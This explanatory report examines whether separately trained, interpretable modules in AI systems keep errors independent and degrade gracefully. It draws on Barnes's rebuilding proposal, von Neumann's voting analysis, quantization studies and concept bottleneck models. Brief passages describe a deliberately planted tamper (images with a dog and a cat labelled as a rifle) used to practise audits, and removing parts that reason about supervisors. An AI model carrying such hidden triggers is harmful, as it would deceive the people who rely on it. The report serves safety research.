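# Modular AI systems with separately trained, interpretable modules: do their errors stay independent, and do they fail gracefully?

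## What is the proposal, and what does it claim about errors?

Engineers assemble a modular AI system from parts, each with its own inputs, outputs and stated job. The core of most present-day AI is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. The finished network is not modular in this sense, because nobody writes down what each part is for. Some AI safety researchers would rather build the system from smaller networks whose jobs people have specified in advance. They hope that mistakes in the small networks would then make the whole system less capable, but not dangerous.

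A program that finds cars in photographs could be built from four networks, each trained separately on examples that people have labelled by hand. One small network finds windows and reports where they are, another does the same for wheels, and a third does it for car bodies. The fourth receives only these three reports, not the photograph, and works out where a car is likely to be. If the written description of a wheel mistakenly leaves out wheels that are half behind a mudguard, the program will miss some cars. It will still do nothing except detect cars, though less well, and anyone who reads the description can work out which cars it will miss.

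Each of these networks is a module. Its specification describes what it should output for each input, and its interface is the form in which it passes that output on, here a list of places in a picture. A module error is any difference between what the module outputs and what its specification requires. The wheel module is trained separately, which means it learns from pictures in which people have marked the wheels and gets no signal from whether the whole program found the car. Under joint training, also called end-to-end training, all the modules would learn together from the final answer. Joint training tends to be more efficient, but it lets the meaning of the interface drift. If the car module does better when the wheel module reports a headlamp as a wheel, joint training will teach the wheel module to do so, and its list of wheels will then include headlamps.

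### From an opaque network to a described one

The car detector is an example from Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher (alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend). On 29 December 2021 Barnes posted *Reverse-engineering using interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, a site where such researchers discuss their work. The post sets out a procedure in four steps:

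1. Train a large network in the ordinary way, on data that nobody has vetted. Nobody trusts the result.
2. Use interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the parts of a network compute, to write a description of each part in terms people understand.
3. Read the description, find whatever the network ought not to be doing, and write a corrected version.
4. Build a new model from the corrected description. For each part, people carry out the described job by hand on sample inputs, and a small model learns to imitate them.

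The researchers begin with an opaque network because it has learned from far more data than any person could read, and has found patterns and ways of splitting a task into pieces that designers would otherwise have to invent. They keep those findings for the design and discard the network, since the aim is a final system without one.

The rebuilding starts with the lowest-level modules. For a module that detects edges, people look at small regions of images and say whether each one contains an edge, and a small model learns to give the same answers. For higher-level modules, people see only the lower modules' outputs, in a readable form, instead of the image, and they produce the output that the specification calls for. Because people can read everything that passes between modules, they can also remove parts of the model. Barnes gives the example of removing any part that reasons about the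 model's human supervisors.

Real networks do contain something like the car detector. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in parts of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. (A neuron is a basic unit of the network that adds up weighted inputs and passes on a single number.) In one of the middle layers, they found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, no neuron detects only cars, and the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suspect that it saves neurons, because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place and a later layer can tell them apart. Anyone who wants to specify a car module for that layer must first separate the car signal from the dog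 signal.

Trials so far have covered parts of the procedure. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) replaced parts of a single block of a small language model with written explanations, and the model's performance fell. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) set the weights of transformers (the type of network behind language models) directly with code, without training, and tested whether a 200-word description was enough to rebuild a model. On algorithmic tasks, all 13 rebuilt models scored 100% on hidden test data. On language tasks, the rebuilt models lost about 1.4 points on average. The researchers also confirmed that no rebuilt model had taken its weights from the task data, through either training or text statistics.

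On algorithmic tasks, the results from models rebuilt with the 200-word description were 1.74 times the size of the originals, compared with 2,043 times for control models rebuilt without it. So the description did carry information about how the original worked. On language tasks, though, the rebuilt models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.74 with the originals' (0.51 for the control). A model can nearly match another's score and still get different cases wrong. People had also designed these transformers to be transparent, which makes them a much easier starting point than an ordinary trained network, where a single neuron may respond to both cars and dogs.

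### What a misreading should cost

Barnes's central claim is that mistakes in interpretation should lead to performance failures rather than safety failures. In a performance failure, the system does its task badly or not at all, without serious harm. In a safety failure, it causes serious harm or pursues something its designers did not intend.

This procedure differs from an audit, in which researchers work out what a finished network does and then use that same network. If they misread it, its behavior stays the same and they use it with a false picture of what it does. For example, if the original car neuron also responds to a certain dealer's logo and the auditors overlook this, the logo will still activate the neuron after the audit. If researchers make the same oversight when rebuilding the network, their description omits logos, people label the examples according to that description,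 and the new module never learns about logos. The module may be less accurate on pictures in which the logo was a useful clue, but it does not inherit the undocumented response.

This argument is good but limited, and rebuilding a network takes a lot of work. An audit can be worthwhile if it finds one dangerous thing, whereas a rebuild has to recover nearly everything useful that the first network does, or the new model will not be able to compete with it. Barnes grants that this may demand more of interpretability than auditing would. People may also lack words for the concepts the first network uses. They could still copy its operations one by one at the lowest level, but they could not tell from this faithful description whether the network is doing something objectionable.

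The post therefore also allows partial versions. Researchers could replace one part of a trained network with a component they understand and leave the rest unchanged, or they could run a small uninterpreted network beside the readable modules to recover lost accuracy. In either case, the argument about logos covers only the parts that people rebuilt, and the remaining black box can retain any behavior it had learned.

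Much of the proposal's appeal comes from ordinary engineering practice. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that people who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants argue for safety by showing that the system behaves as specified and that they have analysed all the hazards. Developers of large neural networks find out what the system can do after training, and have no earlier specification to check it against. A set of specified modules would provide one, but the paper expresses doubt that breaking a system down by specification can support a safety argument alone, because abilities can emerge that no requirement covers.

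Barnes explicitly assumes that one can trust "IID supervised learning", meaning that if people can label any example in a body of data, it is possible to train a model that imitates their labels perfectly on that data. Supervised learning is training on inputs that come with the right answers. IID stands for independent and identically distributed, which means that all the examples, in training and in use, come from the same source, and no example influences another. This independence is between examples and is unrelated to whether two modules err together.

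This is a strong assumption. If it held literally, every module would have zero error on such data, and only mistakes in the written description would remain. In practice, training leaves some module error. The assumption also covers only inputs that resemble the training data, so it doesn't guarantee that a wheel module trained on daytime photographs will work on photographs taken at night.

### Earlier versions

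The idea of getting safety from narrow, limited parts is older than Barnes's post. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) assumed that somebody has an opaque AI system that can improve other AI systems, and asked how people could use it without much risk. In his plan, the opaque system first writes the most compact learner it can, one that still learns well but contains as little knowledge as possible (MDL stands for minimum description length). Making the learner compact should remove vocabulary and plans about the outside world, because they take up space without helping it learn in general. People then teach copies of this learner one narrow subject each, and keep track of everything they feed in. Finally, they connect the specialists through fixed interfaces, which accept a task description and return a result in the notation of the field, such as a mathematical expression.

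Drexler's worked example is a system for engineering design. A chat-and-sketch program talks with the user, and another module turns the conversation into a formal, physical description of the task. Other modules generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator files the good ones in a catalogue. The engineering modules don't need to process the user's language.

Distillation today means training a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing model or group of models. Drexler used the word slightly differently, to mean preserving the ability to learn and dropping the rest. His plan relies for safety on what the specialists do not know, whereas Barnes's relies on what people have written down about them. But Drexler did raise the question of independence. His list of open problems asks which safety measures one can treat as independent, so that their probabilities multiply,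 and which share common failure modes. That question applies to his own plan, because all the specialists descend from one learner and a flaw in that learner would be present in all of them.

Stuart Armstrong took up the idea in *Intelligence modules* (2015), a short note that credits Drexler. It imagines an AI with separate modules for motivation, estimating probabilities, modelling the world and understanding language. Armstrong worried that a module might contain more than its job requires, and that modules might be overfitted to each other, so that the language module works perfectly but only inside this one design. His remedies include adding noise, so that each module has to work with slightly altered neighbours, and imagining the module connected to modules made by different AIs. Separate training partly addresses the overfitting, because a module that has never received a signal from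 its neighbours has had less chance to learn their quirks, though it can still pick up the same quirks from the same data.

A few years later, Daniel Filan's *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) considered how to understand a network's mechanism part by part. In the discussion of it, someone suggested building a general AI from separately trained modules. The reply was that it is unclear how to combine small modules with concrete jobs into a general AI, and that anyone who combines a huge number of them has to hope that the errors do not cascade. Large modules with complicated jobs avoid that problem but are hard to interpret.

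*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), another researcher's account of Olah's thinking on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), contrasts auditing with building. Auditing gives developers a second chance to catch problems before release. To practise it, Olah's team had one researcher tamper with a network, for example so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to find the change using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. "Deliberate design" goes further, because engineers would understand why their models work and use that understanding to build the next ones. The account compares this with building bridges. Someone who has only seen people pile up wood may not realise why a bigger bridge is dangerous, but someone who has seen a proper structural analysis would notice if one were missing.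 The account also describes "microscope AI", in which people train a network only to study what it has learned, then act on that knowledge themselves. Barnes presents the rebuilding procedure as one way to implement microscope AI.

Some of this has since become a research field. The language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses more than a hundred thousand concepts, far more than earlier models of its kind. It builds on the concept bottleneck, a technique that passes a model's predictions through a layer of concepts people can understand. In this report's terms, that layer is a readable interface inside the model, but having one doesn't mean the parts on either side were trained separately.

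### Do the errors have to be independent?

Unless we assume that training is perfect, Barnes's argument requires something like independence of module errors, which Barnes does not list as a premise.

Two modules' errors are independent if knowing whether one module is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is. Suppose a wheel module and a window module are each wrong on one picture in twenty. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on the same picture about once in 400 pictures. If the window module is always wrong on the same pictures as the wheel module, both are wrong on one picture in twenty, which is twenty times as often. Testing each module alone would not reveal the difference, because each has the same error rate in both cases.

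Being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent, because correlation measures only the linear relation between two errors. For example, say the wheel module places wheels ten pixels too far left in a third of the pictures, ten pixels too far right in another third, and correctly in the rest. The window module makes windows five pixels too large in every picture where the wheels are misplaced and in no others. The correlation between the two errors is zero because the left and right cases cancel, even though the window error can be predicted exactly from the wheel error.

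Suppose a vehicle uses the car detector to brake for cars ahead. If the wheel module misses a car's wheels in one image but the other modules still detect windows and a body, the reports conflict, so the car module can lower its confidence or the vehicle can slow down. But if heavy rain blurs the camera image, the window, wheel and body modules may all miss the car at once. Their reports then agree that there are no windows, wheels or body, so the car module reports an empty road, as its specification requires. This is a safety failure even though nobody misread the original network and no module has a hidden aim. Engineers call it a common-cause failure, in which several modules fail together because of one shared cause.

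A defender of the proposal could answer that trust in supervised learning never extended to rain if the training pictures contained none. That is true, but the system's safety would then depend on its inputs resembling the training pictures, and a readable description would not protect anyone when they don't.

Some of the efficiency measures in Barnes's post would make the modules' errors more likely to share a cause. To reduce the number of human labels needed, Barnes suggests training one general imitator, a fairly large model that takes the description of any component and acts as that component. Every module would then be the same model with different instructions, so all of them would share its blind spots. To reduce computing, Barnes suggests distilling the finished assembly into a single large network. People could still run the assembly on any example they wanted to check, but the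 network in daily use would no longer have separate parts.

Graceful degradation means that performance falls gradually as errors grow, without a safety failure. Independent errors are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If one module's output determines whether a vehicle brakes, an error in that module can cause a crash even if it is unrelated to errors in other modules. Mud on a shared camera lens would deprive every module of visual input at once, but a vehicle that stops whenever its camera is blocked would handle that safely.

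Recent writing on AI agents (systems in which a language model plans and calls on other tools) often conflates the two. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), which covers applications such as power systems, robotics and communication networks, concludes that modularity is itself a source of trust because it keeps any one component's failure local and open to inspection. This is plausible when a failure starts in one component and a later check catches it. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) is more skeptical. It argues that existing tools can often explain a single component well enough, but when a whole system fails while serving many users at once, investigators may face thousands of component-level explanations with no method for combining them to find the cause. In the rain example, investigators would find three modules that each missed something and one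 that worked perfectly.

The first experiment Barnes wanted to see would replace the outputs of some neurons in a well-understood vision network with human judgements, over perhaps a hundred images, and measure how far accuracy falls. Accuracy alone would not show whether the mistakes coincide, but a record of which images each replacement got wrong would help. Two replacements that each err on one image in twenty should make about five joint errors in a hundred images if their mistakes always coincide, and most likely none if they are independent.

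## When do small module errors stay small, and when do they add up?

When every module in a system is slightly wrong, the system's answer can be badly wrong if the errors add up, or still good if they cancel. Simple arithmetic shows when to expect each outcome.

### Adding errors

Suppose twenty modules each contribute to a single score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a car is ahead. Each module's error is how much it pushes the score up or down. Assume for now that each module's errors average zero over many pictures, and that their typical size, the standard deviation σ, is the same for every module. Its square, σ², is the variance, or average squared error.

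The total error is the sum of the n individual errors. Squaring that sum gives n squares, one per module, which average σ² each. It also gives n(n − 1) products of one module's error with another's. If the errors are uncorrelated, these products average zero, because the positive and negative ones balance. Otherwise they average ρσ², where ρ is the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If every pair of modules has the same correlation, then:

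variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 20 modules and σ = 0.01, the typical total error is 0.045 if the errors are uncorrelated. It rises to 0.116 at a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.20 if all the errors point the same way.

Weak correlations matter because there are so many pairs of modules. A correlation of only 0.05 nearly doubles the variance with 20 modules and multiplies it by about 51 with 1,000. So the more modules a system has, the less correlation its designers can tolerate. A slight negative correlation would help just as much. With 20 modules and ρ = −1/19, the errors would always cancel exactly.

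The formula leaves out shared bias. Suppose the same people label the windows, wheels and car bodies, and always draw their boxes a little too large. If this raises every module's contribution by 0.01, the total is 0.20 too high on every picture. The modules' errors can still have zero correlation, because correlation measures how errors vary around their averages, and a constant bias doesn't vary.

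### Gain

So far, every error has reached the final score at its original size. In a chain, where each module works on the output of the one before, later modules can magnify or shrink an error. A module's gain is the factor by which it multiplies an error it receives. If every module has a gain of 1.2, an error made by the first of twenty modules passes through 19 more and ends up about 32 times as large (1.2¹⁹), so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.32.

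The other modules add errors along the way, and the later ones have fewer stages in which to grow. For a chain of twenty modules that each add an error of typical size 0.01, the typical final error is:

| Gain per stage | Uncorrelated errors | Correlation 0.3 | Fully aligned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 0.045 | 0.116 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 1.87 |

(A score between 0 and 1 can't be off by 1.87, of course. A real chain with that much gain would simply produce a score unrelated to the picture.)

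In this example, gain matters more than correlation. Fully aligned errors at a gain of 0.8 do about as much damage as uncorrelated errors at a gain of 1. Uncorrelated errors at a gain of 1.2 do almost three times as much damage as fully aligned errors at a gain of 1. Even if module errors were shown to be perfectly independent, we could not tell whether the system would work without knowing something about the gain.

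Researchers can measure gain in language models. Engineers often round a trained model's weights to save memory, which is called quantization. Every layer then computes something slightly different, and researchers can measure the difference exactly by running the original model alongside. The quantized layers form a long chain of slightly wrong parts, though they aren't modules in Barnes's sense, because nobody specified their jobs and they were trained together.

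*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much an error can grow in such chains. Each layer adds its result to the input it received, so if its own computation can magnify a difference in its input by at most K, the layer can multiply an inherited error by up to 1 + K. An early error can grow by the product of these factors over all later layers. With K = 0.2, each layer's factor is 1.2, the same gain as before. The bound assumes that every layer magnifies the error as much as it can.

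Real models usually do much better than that. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tracked errors through the layers of Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. A simple rule reproduced the growth well: the squared error leaving a layer, relative to the signal, is G times the squared error entering it, plus a new contribution Q. G corresponds to the square of the gain in the table because it applies to squared errors. If G stays at 0.8, the squared error levels off at five times Q. If G is 1, each layer adds another Q. If G stays above 1, the squared error grows exponentially.

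In the smaller models, the middle layers kept amplifying the error. In the larger ones, most layers left it unchanged or shrank it slightly, though a few isolated layers amplified it. At every depth, the error inherited from earlier layers exceeded the error the current layer added, so testing each layer on clean inputs would have missed most of the error.

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, found that in a trained model with 32 billion weights, the error a layer adds tends to point against the error it inherits, so the two partly cancel. In the same network with random weights, new and inherited errors were almost unrelated, and the final error was 5.5 times as large. When the researchers removed the cancellation from 32 of the trained model's middle layers while keeping each new error the same size, the final relative error nearly tripled.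 Almost all of the cancellation came from the way layers respond to a shifted input, and hardly any from rounding errors that happened to point in a useful direction. In the terms used above, the layers' response lowers the gain.

This is awkward for the modular proposal, because unrelated errors led to the worse outcome in these experiments. Errors did less harm in a network whose parts had been trained together and corrected one another. Chen and colleagues leave open what in training produces this correction, so separately trained modules might learn it too, but these experiments give no reason to expect that.

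A partial remedy is to fit each part of a system to the actual outputs of the parts before it. Some quantization methods adjust each layer this way, using the outputs of the already rounded layers before it, and according to *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* this corrects part of the inherited error. Designers of a modular system could likewise train the car module on the wheel module's real reports, including its mistakes, with people supplying the right answers. No training signal would flow back to the wheel module, so its list of wheels would keep its meaning. However, the car module would then suit one particular wheel module, which is the kind of overfitting that Armstrong worried about.

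Errors are more likely to add up when a system reuses the same part. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layers several times, so the same rounded weights act on the error at each pass. *LoopQuant* (2026) measured this error in two such models as they solved school mathematics problems. With conventional rounding methods, the error built up and spiked periodically, and even moderate errors could grow from pass to pass. An AI agent that repeatedly feeds a module's output back into the same module has the same structure.

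### Thresholds

Most systems eventually turn a number into a decision, and a small error in the number can reverse the decision. Suppose a vehicle brakes whenever the car score is above 0.5, and that on a certain road the score would be 0.52 if every module were perfect. An error of −0.03 lowers it to 0.49, so the vehicle doesn't brake.

If the perfect score is 0.70, the same vehicle has a margin of 0.20. Suppose the twenty modules have a gain of 1 and their total error follows a normal distribution. With uncorrelated errors, the score falls below 0.5 and the car is missed about four times in a million. With a correlation of 0.3, this happens about 4% of the time. The correlation makes the typical error 2.6 times as large, but it makes missed cars about ten thousand times as common.

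Thresholds also remove errors, which is why digital electronics uses them. If the score would be 0.95 without any error, a small error will rarely change the decision, and the next module receives a clean "yes". A threshold therefore has very low gain far from the dividing line and very high gain close to it. How much this matters depends on how often inputs fall near the line and how much harm a wrong decision does there.

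Chen and colleagues found that rounding changed a language model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) at 8 to 13% of positions, depending on the text, yet its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. Presumably many of the changes were between tokens the model rated almost equally. But the researchers compared the original and rounded models one token at a time on identical text, so their analysis doesn't cover what happens when a model writes freely and a changed token becomes part of its next input.

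Performance can also drop sharply as errors grow, so tests with small errors may not predict the effect of larger ones. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of its above-chance performance a model kept after its weights were rounded. The 14-billion-weight model kept 98% when each weight could take 16 values, 88% with 8 values, and 8% with 4.

### Chains and votes

Some systems work only if every module is right. If twenty modules are each right 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all twenty are right 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. If they always fail on the same inputs, all twenty are right 99% of the time. So in this kind of system, making the modules' failures independent rather than correlated lowers reliability.

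However, correlation bunches failures together without changing their average number, which is 0.2 failed modules per input in both cases. With independent failures, most inputs that cause any failure affect only one module, but with coinciding failures, every such input makes all twenty fail. If harm is proportional to the number of failed modules, the average harm is the same. If it is proportional to the square of that number, coinciding failures do about 17 times as much harm on average. For a safety argument, the rare input on which every module fails may matter more than the success rate.

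With voting, by contrast, three modules do the same job and the system takes the majority answer. If each module is wrong 1% of the time and their failures are independent, at least two are wrong about 0.03% of the time. If they always fail together, the error rate stays at 1%.

John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956) analyzes how well majority voting can limit errors in systems built from unreliable parts. His basic part takes three yes-or-no inputs and outputs the majority, but malfunctions with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η, however the inputs are related. This bound is larger than η, so it grows along a chain of parts until it is useless. But if the input errors are independent and all three inputs should agree,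 the bound falls to ε + 3η². With ε = 0.1% and η = 1%, these conditions lower the bound from 3.1% to 0.13%.

Von Neumann's construction triplicates parts and votes at every stage, which can hold errors at a steady low level however deep the machine is. It works if each part fails less than 0.73% of the time, and no refinement of it can work if parts fail one time in six or more. It is impractical, though, because each further stage triples the number of parts, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 10⁷⁶ of them. Another of his schemes uses fewer parts. It carries each signal on a bundle of parallel lines and counts it as a "yes" if at least 93% of them are active, or a "no" if at most 7% are. If parts fail 0.5% of the time, a basic operation goes wrong about 3% of the time with bundles of 1,000 lines, but only two or three times in ten billion with bundles of 10,000.

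These figures depend on the errors staying independent. When one part's output splits into three lines, any mistake in it appears on all three, so von Neumann had to shuffle the lines between rounds of voting. Without the shuffling, a machine with feedback can preserve its mistakes or amplify them. He also assumed that each part fails at a constant rate, whatever its inputs and history, an assumption he called unrealistic.

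Assuming independent errors is even less realistic for trained networks, which mostly fail because of what is in the input. Three wheel detectors trained on the same daylight photographs may all miss the same wheel at dusk, and shuffling their outputs won't change that. Barnes's car detector also has only one module for each job, and checking wheels against windows and a body provides much weaker redundancy than three votes on the same question.

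Safety engineers often use the beta-factor model to account for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from causes that disable all the parts at once, and that the rest are independent. If β is one tenth for the three voting modules, shared causes make the vote fail 0.1% of the time. Independent failures, now 0.9% per module, make it fail another 0.02% of the time. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate with full independence.

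Adding modules barely helps when some failures share a cause. With five voters and fully independent failures, the vote would be wrong about 0.001% of the time. With β at one tenth, it is wrong just over 0.1% of the time, because adding voters doesn't prevent errors from a cause that affects them all. Lowering β would help more than adding a sixth or seventh module.

β is hard to estimate. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, engineers estimate it by scoring answers to a checklist about design and operation. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in digital control systems. It describes a common-cause failure as needing both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that links the parts to that cause. Copies of one program are an obvious example because they all contain the same bugs. Using one general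 model as every module, which Barnes suggests to save labour, would also be a coupling mechanism, and it could push β towards 1 for any failure that starts in that model.

Real failures seldom divide neatly into shared and private. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) describes errors in groups of language models as strongly correlated, and treats each error as the product of both shared and private causes. Each model has an underlying score on a question, which combines a factor common to all the models, roughly the question's difficulty, with the model's own random noise. The model errs when its score falls below a threshold. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, adding models cannot reduce the group's error rate below a certain level. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between their scores is 0.3, even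 the best way of combining infinitely many models leaves about 6% of answers wrong.

### Uncorrelated errors that arrive together

Uncorrelated errors need not be independent, and the difference matters most when large errors coincide. Suppose the wheel and window modules each misplace their objects by one pixel in 99 pictures out of 100. In the remaining picture, low sun shines into the lens and both are off by 20 pixels. In every picture, a separate coin toss for each module decides whether its error goes left or right, so the errors are uncorrelated even though the large ones always occur together.

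The coin tosses make the correlation exactly zero. Each module is badly wrong in one picture in 100. If the errors were independent, both modules would be badly wrong in one picture in 10,000, but here both are badly wrong in one in 100.

With twenty such modules, the variance formula still holds and gives a typical total error of 10 pixels. That is correct as an overall average, but it describes hardly any of the pictures, because the typical total is about 4.5 pixels in good light and about 89 in low sun. A test on 100 pictures has a better than one in three chance of including none taken in low sun, which would make the modules look excellent.

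The same problem affects the braking vehicle, because the figure of four in a million assumed a bell curve. If we know only that the twenty errors are uncorrelated, average zero and have a typical size of 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, guarantees that the total error reaches 0.20 at most one time in 20. The difference between the two figures comes entirely from assumptions about extreme cases.

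Quantized models also have extreme cases. Chen and colleagues found that at about 0.28% of positions, the self-correction was too weak and the quantized model's internal state ended up far from the original's. Some but not all of these cases led to failures in the output. The researchers excluded them from their main error-growth averages and studied them separately. That is reasonable for describing a model's typical behavior, but a safety argument has to address these cases. A system that searches for inputs its modules rate highly may also land on them far more often than it would by chance.

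### When the claim follows

In general engineering, Dymond (2021) explains in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, graceful degradation means that a system loses as little performance as possible when some of its parts stop working. In machine learning, it can mean keeping the loss of performance small as inputs become less like the training data. Unusual inputs are the harder test for a modular system, because a single one, such as the image blurred by rain, can affect every module.

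The arithmetic does support the claim that small module errors produce small harm, under four conditions:

1. The errors have no shared bias, and their correlations are close to zero. Otherwise the total grows in proportion to the number of modules, or nearly so, instead of its square root.
2. Gain is bounded, ideally at or below 1 per stage. A few stages with higher gain are tolerable if others make up for them.
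3. No sharp threshold lies close to the scores that the system meets in use.
4. Harm grows smoothly with the final error. If each further 0.01 of error adds at most a fixed amount of harm, then average harm can't exceed that amount times the typical error in hundredths. For twenty uncorrelated modules at a gain of 1, that is about four and a half times the fixed amount.

Under these conditions, uncorrelated errors are enough to keep the average harm low. To rule out a rare disaster, we also need to know that large errors don't occur together, which requires the errors to be independent or nearly so.

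Whether the fourth condition holds depends on what the system controls, so improving the modules can't make it hold. A program that sorts holiday photographs meets the condition, because a somewhat larger error puts only a few more photographs in the wrong album. The braking vehicle doesn't meet it, because with a perfect score of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.50, an error of −0.19 does no harm but an error of −0.21 may cause a collision. Its designers could make the vehicle slow down gradually as the score rises, starting well below 0.5. The consequences of an error would then grow gradually with its size, but the vehicle would do a good deal of unnecessary braking.

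## Do separately trained modules do what they were specified to do?

Developers have to turn a specification into examples with correct answers before they can train a network on it, and a module can match nearly all of those examples while doing a different job. For example, if every wheel in the training pictures stands on a dark shadow, a module meant to detect wheels can pass its tests by detecting shadows. Whether a module does its stated job therefore depends on where the correct answers come from and what else it can learn from the examples.

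### Where the right answers come from

The most direct source of training labels is people, who mark whether each named concept, such as a wheel or a red wing, is present in a picture. The module's designers train it to give the same answers, then test it on other labelled pictures.

An existing network can also supply the answers. Engineers run it on ordinary data, record the inputs and outputs of one of its blocks, and train a new block to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. This needs no human labels, so examples are easy to produce in large numbers. But the new block is then specified to copy everything the old one does, including behavior nobody has documented. If the old block responds to a car dealer's logo, the new one will learn to do so too.

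In the rebuilding proposal, a person or a language model produces the answers by following the written description, and sees only what the module will see. This can be harder than ordinary labelling, because someone who receives only a list of windows, wheels and car bodies may be unable to mark a car whose wheels are hidden, even if they could do so with the whole photograph. If a language model produces the answers, its misreadings of the description become part of the training target.

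### Training apart and training together

Of the ways to specify a module, researchers have studied human labels most thoroughly, in concept bottleneck models. In these models, a concept network scores the input on each named concept, and a final module works out the answer from those scores alone. The car detector has the same structure. *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, 2023) suggested using concept bottlenecks for almost the same purpose, to check that a detected car has wheels, windows and a license plate.

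Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent:** the concept network learns from labelled inputs, and the final module learns from the true concept labels. The parts first meet when the system is in use.
- **Sequential:** the concept network learns in the same way, but the final module learns from the concept network's actual scores, mistakes included.
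- **Joint:** both parts learn at once. Training minimizes the error in the final answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a small λ lets the concepts drift.

Independent and sequential training both count as separate training, because no signal flows back from the final module to the concept network.

One task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with either of the other methods. An ordinary network with no concept labels had an error of 0.441, so separate training barely reduced accuracy. It reduced accuracy more on the other task, which was to name a bird's species from 112 concepts. Fitting the final module to real scores didn't help there, since sequential training gave 24.3% wrong answers and independent training 24.0%.

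*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on three sets of photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Independent | Joint | No concepts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.0 | 80.1 | 82.5 | Koh and colleagues |
| Birds | 63.9 | 70.8 | 91.9 | Galliamov and colleagues |
| Animals | 85.2 | 87.6 | 89.3 | Galliamov and colleagues |
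| Objects | 79.2 | 79.7 | 86.6 | Galliamov and colleagues |

The two teams used different set-ups, so their bird figures aren't comparable. Within each row, separate training does between half a point and seven points worse than joint training. The gap between using no concepts and joint training is sometimes larger, so having to use named concepts can hurt performance more than training the parts separately.

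In the bird experiments by Koh and colleagues, the concept network got 3.4% of concepts wrong, or about 3.8 of the 112 for an average bird. If those mistakes were independent and equally common for every concept, only about 2% of birds would have all their concepts right. Yet the independently trained model named the species correctly for 76% of birds. Either the final module tolerated several wrong concepts or the mistakes were concentrated in a minority of photographs, and average accuracy can't show which.

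Joint training lost its advantage when the image backgrounds changed. For training, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and for testing they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network then got 62.7% of birds wrong, while the independent and joint models both got 48.2% wrong. Each concept occurs in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. This result favors models that use named concepts, although they still failed badly, with nearly half the birds misclassified.

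A concept bottleneck also lets an expert correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with true values. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as one would expect, since its final module had learned from true values. But in a joint model with λ set to 0.01, corrections made the answers slightly worse, so its final module was not using the "bone spur" score only as a measure of whether a bone spur was present.

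### When a score carries more than its name

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named after. This can happen because the score is usually a number between 0 and 1, while the concept is often just yes or no. For example, a wheel module might output 0.97 for wheels on cars and 0.91 for wheels on lorries. Both count as "yes", so the module will test as perfectly accurate, but the next module can use the difference to tell cars from lorries.

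In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed leakage simply by training x-ray models with only one concept each and comparing them with a model that received the concept's true value. If a score carries only its concept, it can't do much better than the true value. For the ten concepts, the true values gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, and independently trained models had similar errors of 0.58 to 0.79. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so a single concept's score carried nearly all the information the final module needed.

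Ordinary accuracy tests don't show whether a concept score carries information about something other than its concept. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on the same artificial task, and both got about 99% of concepts and 99% of final answers right. When they replaced every concept score with its true value, one model did as well as the true concepts allow, and the other fell 30 percentage points short of that. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people in photographs as male or female, and whose score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

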